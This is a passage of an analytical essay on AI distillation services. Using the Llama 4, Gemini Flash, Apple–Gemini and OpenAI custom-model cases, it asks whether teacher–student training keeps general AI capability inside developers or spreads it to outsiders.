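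## Do these services keep general capability in-house or spread it?

In-house production of specialists requires a teacher that outsiders can't use and students that are good at only one thing. The distillation services sell the teacher to the public and tune the student to one task. Developers also distill models for their own product ranges, and those students are usually general. The main cases sort as follows:

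| | Narrow student | General student |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't use the teacher | In-house production of specialists (no clear example) | Meta's Llama 4 models, and perhaps some of Google's Flash models |
| Outsiders can use the teacher | Students from the distillation services, which are narrow in use but often not in ability | DeepSeek's students of R1, and Flash models that Google trained on a Pro model |

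*Model Maps* (2026), which proposes a way to document how AI models depend on one another, reports that the teacher often comes from the same organization as the student, but that some developers don't disclose the teacher. Apple, for example, did not name the teacher of one of its on-device models. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether a model was distilled in-house.

### Behemoth and Llama 4

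In April 2025 Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. It credited their quality to distillation from a third model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it previewed in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) but did not release.

| | Scout | Maverick | Behemoth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 109 billion | 400 billion | Nearly 2 trillion |
| Parameters in use for each token | 17 billion | 17 billion | 288 billion |
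| Can outsiders use it? | Yes, anyone may download it | Yes, anyone may download it | No |

Meta distilled Maverick from Behemoth, a much larger model, during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text and images. Behemoth apparently had to process most of the same data for its own training, so Meta could use its probabilities to train both models and avoid much of the computation of running Behemoth separately. Meta ran Behemoth again for new data that only Maverick needed.

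The loss combined the teacher's probabilities with the words that actually came next in the training data, and Meta changed the balance between them as training went on. It didn't publish the formula, but a loss of this kind looks like

$$L_t = -\lambda_t \sum_{k} q(k)\,\log p(k) \;-\; (1-\lambda_t)\,\log p(y)$$

where *y* is the real next word and *λ_t* is the weight on the teacher at step *t*. In the earlier support-reply example, suppose the real next word is "refund" and the weight is 0.5. Student A's loss is then 0.78 and Student B's is 0.82, so the better copy still scores better, though by less than it would on the teacher's probabilities alone.

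Because the distillation happened during pre-training, Maverick learned to copy Behemoth on all the training data, whereas the retailer's student copies its teacher only on tickets. Meta calls Maverick a general-purpose model and recommends it for chat, image understanding and creative writing. Maverick's pre-training data covered 200 languages.

How much Behemoth contributed is uncertain. *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent testers found Llama 4 mediocre, and that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company's published results "were fudged a little bit". Even if they are mediocre, the two Llama 4 models are still general models, and anyone can download them.

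Meta therefore withheld the teacher model, Behemoth, and chose what to build, as the in-house proposal requires, but then released general-purpose student models. It doesn't seem to have withheld Behemoth for safety. When Meta previewed Behemoth, it said the model was still training, and Williams notes that Meta still hadn't released it a year later.

Meta gave a safety reason for restricting its next model, Muse Spark, which it launched in April 2026 without publishing the weights. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, said that early training had triggered some high-risk areas, particularly biological risk, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI*. Even so, Meta let the public use Muse Spark through its AI app and website, when it could have released only narrow models made with it.

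### Google's Flash models

Google sells its Gemini models in several sizes, including the large Pro and the smaller, faster Flash. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* confirms that the company distills models of Flash size and below from a teacher's stored probabilities.

Storing them takes a lot of space, since a vocabulary of 250,000 entries would require 250,000 numbers for each token. Google therefore keeps only *k* entries per token. With *k* = 2 in the support-reply example, it would keep "refund" at 0.70 and "replacement" at 0.25 and drop "invoice". If it then rescaled the two numbers to sum to one, they would become 0.74 and 0.26. The student would still learn that "replacement" is a sensible alternative. Google says that this still multiplies the storage by *k*, but that the improvement in its small models justifies it.

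Google uses the same method for models it gives away. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes training smaller open-weight models on the probabilities a large teacher model assigns to each token, using Hinton and colleagues' loss at a temperature of one. Like the Gemini account, it does not identify the teacher.

In *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a February 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, the interviewer asked Jeff Dean whether Google was keeping a larger model in-house and distilling from it. Dean, who is Google's chief AI scientist and co-wrote the 2015 distillation paper, replied that Google has some internal models it doesn't necessarily intend to release, and that it can also distill from its Pro model. Flash models could therefore belong in either row of the table, depending on which teacher Google used.

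Google had already released Gemini 1.5 Pro when it announced 1.5 Flash in May 2024 (Hassabis, 2024, *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents*). By September 2026, the order had changed. Google had released four Flash models in 106 days but had not released Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had promised for June (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*).

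Google discarded some candidates for 3.5 Pro because they didn't improve enough on Flash, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Shao cites. A teacher that is barely better than its student isn't much use, so this is evidence against Google having secretly used the missing Pro model as a teacher, and Shao doesn't report that it did. Google may have had other internal models that were useful as teachers.

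A developer that withholds a teacher model also protects its abilities only for a while if it keeps distilling general-purpose students from it. Dean said that for several generations Google had made each new Flash model as good as the previous generation's Pro, or substantially better. On that record, outsiders get roughly the abilities of Google's best model one generation later, at a much lower price.

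### Apple and Gemini

Apple has trained models on Gemini's outputs, though it has confirmed less than the press first reported. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next Apple Foundation Models, which run Siri and other features, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". In March The Information reported that Google had given Apple "complete access" to Gemini. Apple could train small models on Gemini's answers and reasoning, and could edit Gemini itself, according to MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026). The Information also reported that these smaller models could learn to imitate Gemini's internal computations, as quoted in MacTech's *Apple can now 'distill' Gemini to customize it for Siri* (2026).

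Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, confirmed part of this in June. He told journalists that Apple had "refined" four of its five new models "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). This counts as distillation, but the claims about complete access and internal computations still rest on The Information's report. In its technical announcement, Apple writes that it custom-built the models "in collaboration with Google" and lists synthetic data among the training material, without mentioning Gemini.

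Most of these student models are general-purpose. The only clear specialist among the four is a model for creating and editing images. The larger of the two on-device models has 20 billion parameters and uses between 1 and 4 billion at a time. Apple uses it for dictation and for Siri's new voices, but other software can use it too. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) reports that any script on a Mac with the latest system can send it a prompt. On general text, Apple's graders preferred the smaller on-device model on 45.6 per cent of prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 23.3 per cent. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from Gemini.

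It's less clear whether outsiders could use the teacher model. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that for these models, Apple uses none of the models that Google deploys to its customers. He probably meant the models that run when somebody talks to Siri, but he could also have meant that Apple trained on the outputs of an unreleased Gemini. Either way, Google sells frontier Gemini models to the public, so the arrangement didn't keep that level of capability inside Google.

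Apple got far more from Google than a customer of the Gemini Distillation Service can. Apple's student models run on its own devices, without Google, and Siri will do many of the things the Gemini app does. Google's ordinary terms forbid customers from using Gemini to build a competing model. The widest spread of a closed model's abilities to another company therefore came through a private deal rather than a retail service.

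### Are there any withheld teachers with narrow students?

OpenAI's custom models program looks like a promising candidate for keeping general capability in-house, because OpenAI's own staff do much of the work. *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) describes the program, announced in November 2023, as a way to train models for a specific domain with a dedicated group of OpenAI researchers. This gives OpenAI much closer oversight of each model than a "Distill" button does.

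OpenAI's best-known custom model was built for case law and for Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. Maginative's *OpenAI Announces New Fine-Tuning Features, Expands Custom Model Program* reports that OpenAI changed every step of the training process and added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of legal data. Factual responses reportedly rose by 83 per cent, and lawyers preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's 97 per cent of the time. If the first figure refers to the share of responses that were factual, GPT-4's share was at most 55 per cent, since an 83 per cent increase on anything higher would exceed 100. OpenAI had also invested in Harvey, so neither company was a neutral judge.

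The Harvey model fits the proposal on oversight and partly on narrowness. It doesn't fit on the use of a larger model as a teacher, because the published account describes legal documents as the source of its new knowledge and mentions no larger model writing its training answers. OpenAI also didn't keep general capability in-house, since it sold GPT-4 to everyone.

A second project, for the South Korean telephone company SK Telecom, was further from the proposal because it produced a large general model with extra training on one company's calls. OpenAI's staff spent several weeks helping the company tune GPT-4 itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands fine-tuning offering and believes in custom AI models for businesses* reports that this made call summaries 35 per cent better and recognition of customers' intentions 33 per cent more accurate.

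In May 2026, OpenAI added a closure notice for its self-serve fine-tuning platform to the 2024 announcement. The notice doesn't mention the custom program, so OpenAI may continue to build models to order after its ordinary customers can no longer train their own. That would move it slightly towards in-house production, at least for companies large enough to commission a model.

Safety classifiers, which check prompts or answers for harmful content, fit the narrowness test better. Meta offers two with Llama 4. Llama Guard checks inputs and outputs against a list of hazards, and Prompt Guard detects attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Prompt Guard is about as narrow as a released model can be, since it only outputs a label. Llama Guard is a large language model, so it may have kept more of its original abilities.

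Meta says that it trained Prompt Guard on a large collection of attacks, but not who or what wrote and labeled them. If Meta used an unreleased general model for that work, Prompt Guard would be a true example of the proposal. Apple also uses separate guardrail models for different languages and doesn't describe a teacher for them. *Model Maps* reports that developers' technical reports seldom mention how a released model depends on such guardrails, so there may well be examples that outsiders can't identify.

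But even a perfect example of this kind would serve a different purpose. Meta distributes its classifiers so that developers can deploy its general models more safely, whereas under the in-house proposal, specialist models would replace the general model.

Developers also make many narrow models that they never release. *Model Maps* lists reward models, which score another model's answers during training, among the intermediate products that companies make while building a finished system. In such a project, the company keeps the narrow model and releases the general one, which is the reverse of the proposal.

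A specialist model is not always safer to release than a generalist. According to Shao, Google sells the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash to everyone but offers the cybersecurity version only through a controlled program for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and maintainers of widely used software. The in-house proposal assumes that specialists are safer, which is plausible for support tickets but false for finding flaws in software. A developer that followed the proposal would therefore still have to review each task.

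### The case for a resemblance

The services resemble in-house production in how they divide the work. The provider owns the teacher, the training system and usually the finished student. It decides which models can be teachers and students, as Amazon does with its list of permitted pairs. OpenAI and Microsoft test a student before the customer can use it. Because the provider usually hosts the student, it can also switch the student off, as OpenAI will do with its remaining students in January 2027.

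There is also a resemblance for the public. Distillation moves shoppers' messages to the retailer from a large general model to a small student model. A shopper who tricks the support form into doing something else gets only the small model's abilities, which training on support tickets may have damaged. If thousands of companies did this, far more people would deal with specialist models than with frontier models, and the frontier models would mostly answer the companies' own developers.

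A defender of this reading can add that providers already have the means to impose stricter control. Google approves individual projects for its Gemini service. It could ask what each project is for, test whether the student model's abilities are narrow, and refuse to sell the teacher model separately. The first two steps would need no new technology, but the third would cost Google a lot of revenue.

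### The case against

Providers of these services use their control differently from a developer that makes specialist models in-house. The in-house developer decides which specialists exist, whereas on these platforms the customer decides. No provider documents a test of whether the student model's capabilities are narrow.

The larger objection is that anyone who can buy access to the student can generally buy access to the teacher. A company that wants help with something other than support tickets can send the request to the larger model and get a better answer than the student would give. The shopper has limited access but can open an account too.

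Recent closures suggest that these services did little to keep general capability in-house or to spread it. Amazon withdrew Claude as a teacher on Bedrock but went on selling Claude's answers there. OpenAI is ending fine-tuning while its newest general models stay on sale. Closing services that held general capability in would have let more of it out, and closing an important channel for it would have reduced the supply. Neither seems to have happened, though customers did lose a cheap way to repeat one task.

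Google, OpenAI and Amazon all sold distillation alongside access to the teacher model. If these retail services had replaced that access, they could still have kept general capability in-house.

### What does a student add to the teacher?

If the teacher is already on sale, the services can spread capability only by giving customers something that the teacher's API doesn't. The obvious candidate is more answers for the same money. At the prices in the earlier break-even example, $10,000 buys a million answers from the teacher, or 3.2 million from the student after $2,000 for set-up. This helps a company like Docusign, which could not have afforded to run its teacher on every document. But the extra answers are all of one kind, and the teacher could already give each of them.

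General models have also become cheap, often through the developers' own distillation. At the price Shao gives for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the retailer would pay about $9.40 a week to process 5,000 tickets of 1,000 input and 300 output tokens each, before any charge for reasoning. The retailer wouldn't need to train the model and could also use it to write software. On DeepSWE, a test of making working changes to existing programs, 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each passed about 74 per cent of runs. Flash cost an average of $2.36 per task and Opus $11.84.

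Token volumes suggest that the distilled models providers sell to everyone, such as Google's Flash, matter more for access than the models customers distill for themselves. Google said in mid-2026 that its model APIs were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute, or a trillion about every 45 minutes. Microsoft had said in February that customers had put trillions of tokens in total through their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The comparison is rough, since Google's figure includes Pro models as well as Flash and Microsoft's covers only two models, but the difference is very large.

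Speed is a second gain, and it matters most when a person is waiting or a program has to make many calls in a row. An agent that makes 20 calls in a row takes a minute if each lasts three seconds, but 20 seconds if each lasts one. Dean expects such delays to matter more as people ask for whole software packages instead of a few lines of code. But that work needs broad ability, so a fast general model is likely to suit it better than a student trained on one task.

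A supporter of in-house production would worry most about customers becoming independent of the provider, because nobody can switch off a student model that runs on the customer's own hardware. Among the current services, only Google's service for open models allows this. Its teacher and student models all have open weights, so a competent customer could have downloaded them and done the distillation without Google. The service makes distillation easier and saves the customer from renting and configuring the hardware, but it doesn't release a capability that had been kept secret.

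A distillation service would spread general capability if it passed a closed teacher's abilities to an open student. Google's 2024 interface allowed this, but the current services don't. Google's current Gemini service does train students on reasoning traces that customers can't buy from the teacher, but the students stay with Google, so only a little capability spreads and Google keeps control of it.

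### Specialists or generalists?

Drexler allowed for much of this arrangement, including the use of an untrustworthy general system to make safer, more compact ones. He didn't foresee that the general system would also be sold as a service, at a price low enough to make many of the specialized systems unnecessary.

Dean's experience also favors general models. Though he wasn't discussing Drexler, he told the podcast that they will beat specialized ones in most cases. He gave the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Google first entered with a system that translated problems into a formal language and a separate model for geometry. A year later it used a single general model, close to the one it sold, with more computation for each problem. Dean also remembers distillation beginning with the opposite aim from the in-house proposal. Google had trained about 50 image models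 on different categories, such as mammals or indoor scenes, and wanted to combine them into one model that was practical to run.

One Olympiad doesn't settle the matter, and Dean has a commercial interest in general models because Google sells them. He also sees a place for specialists in fields such as health care, where hospitals have private records that Google can't train on, and robotics, where adding enough data to the main Gemini model would crowd out other skills. In both fields, the specialist learns from data that the general model lacks. An ordinary distilled student doesn't, because its new training answers come from the general model.

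Dean would like modular systems, in which a health module or a package of 200 languages works with a general model when needed. This resembles both Drexler's picture of many cooperating services and the 2015 image system in which specialists worked beside a generalist. A developer selling such a system couldn't keep the generalist entirely to itself, because the general model would be part of the product.
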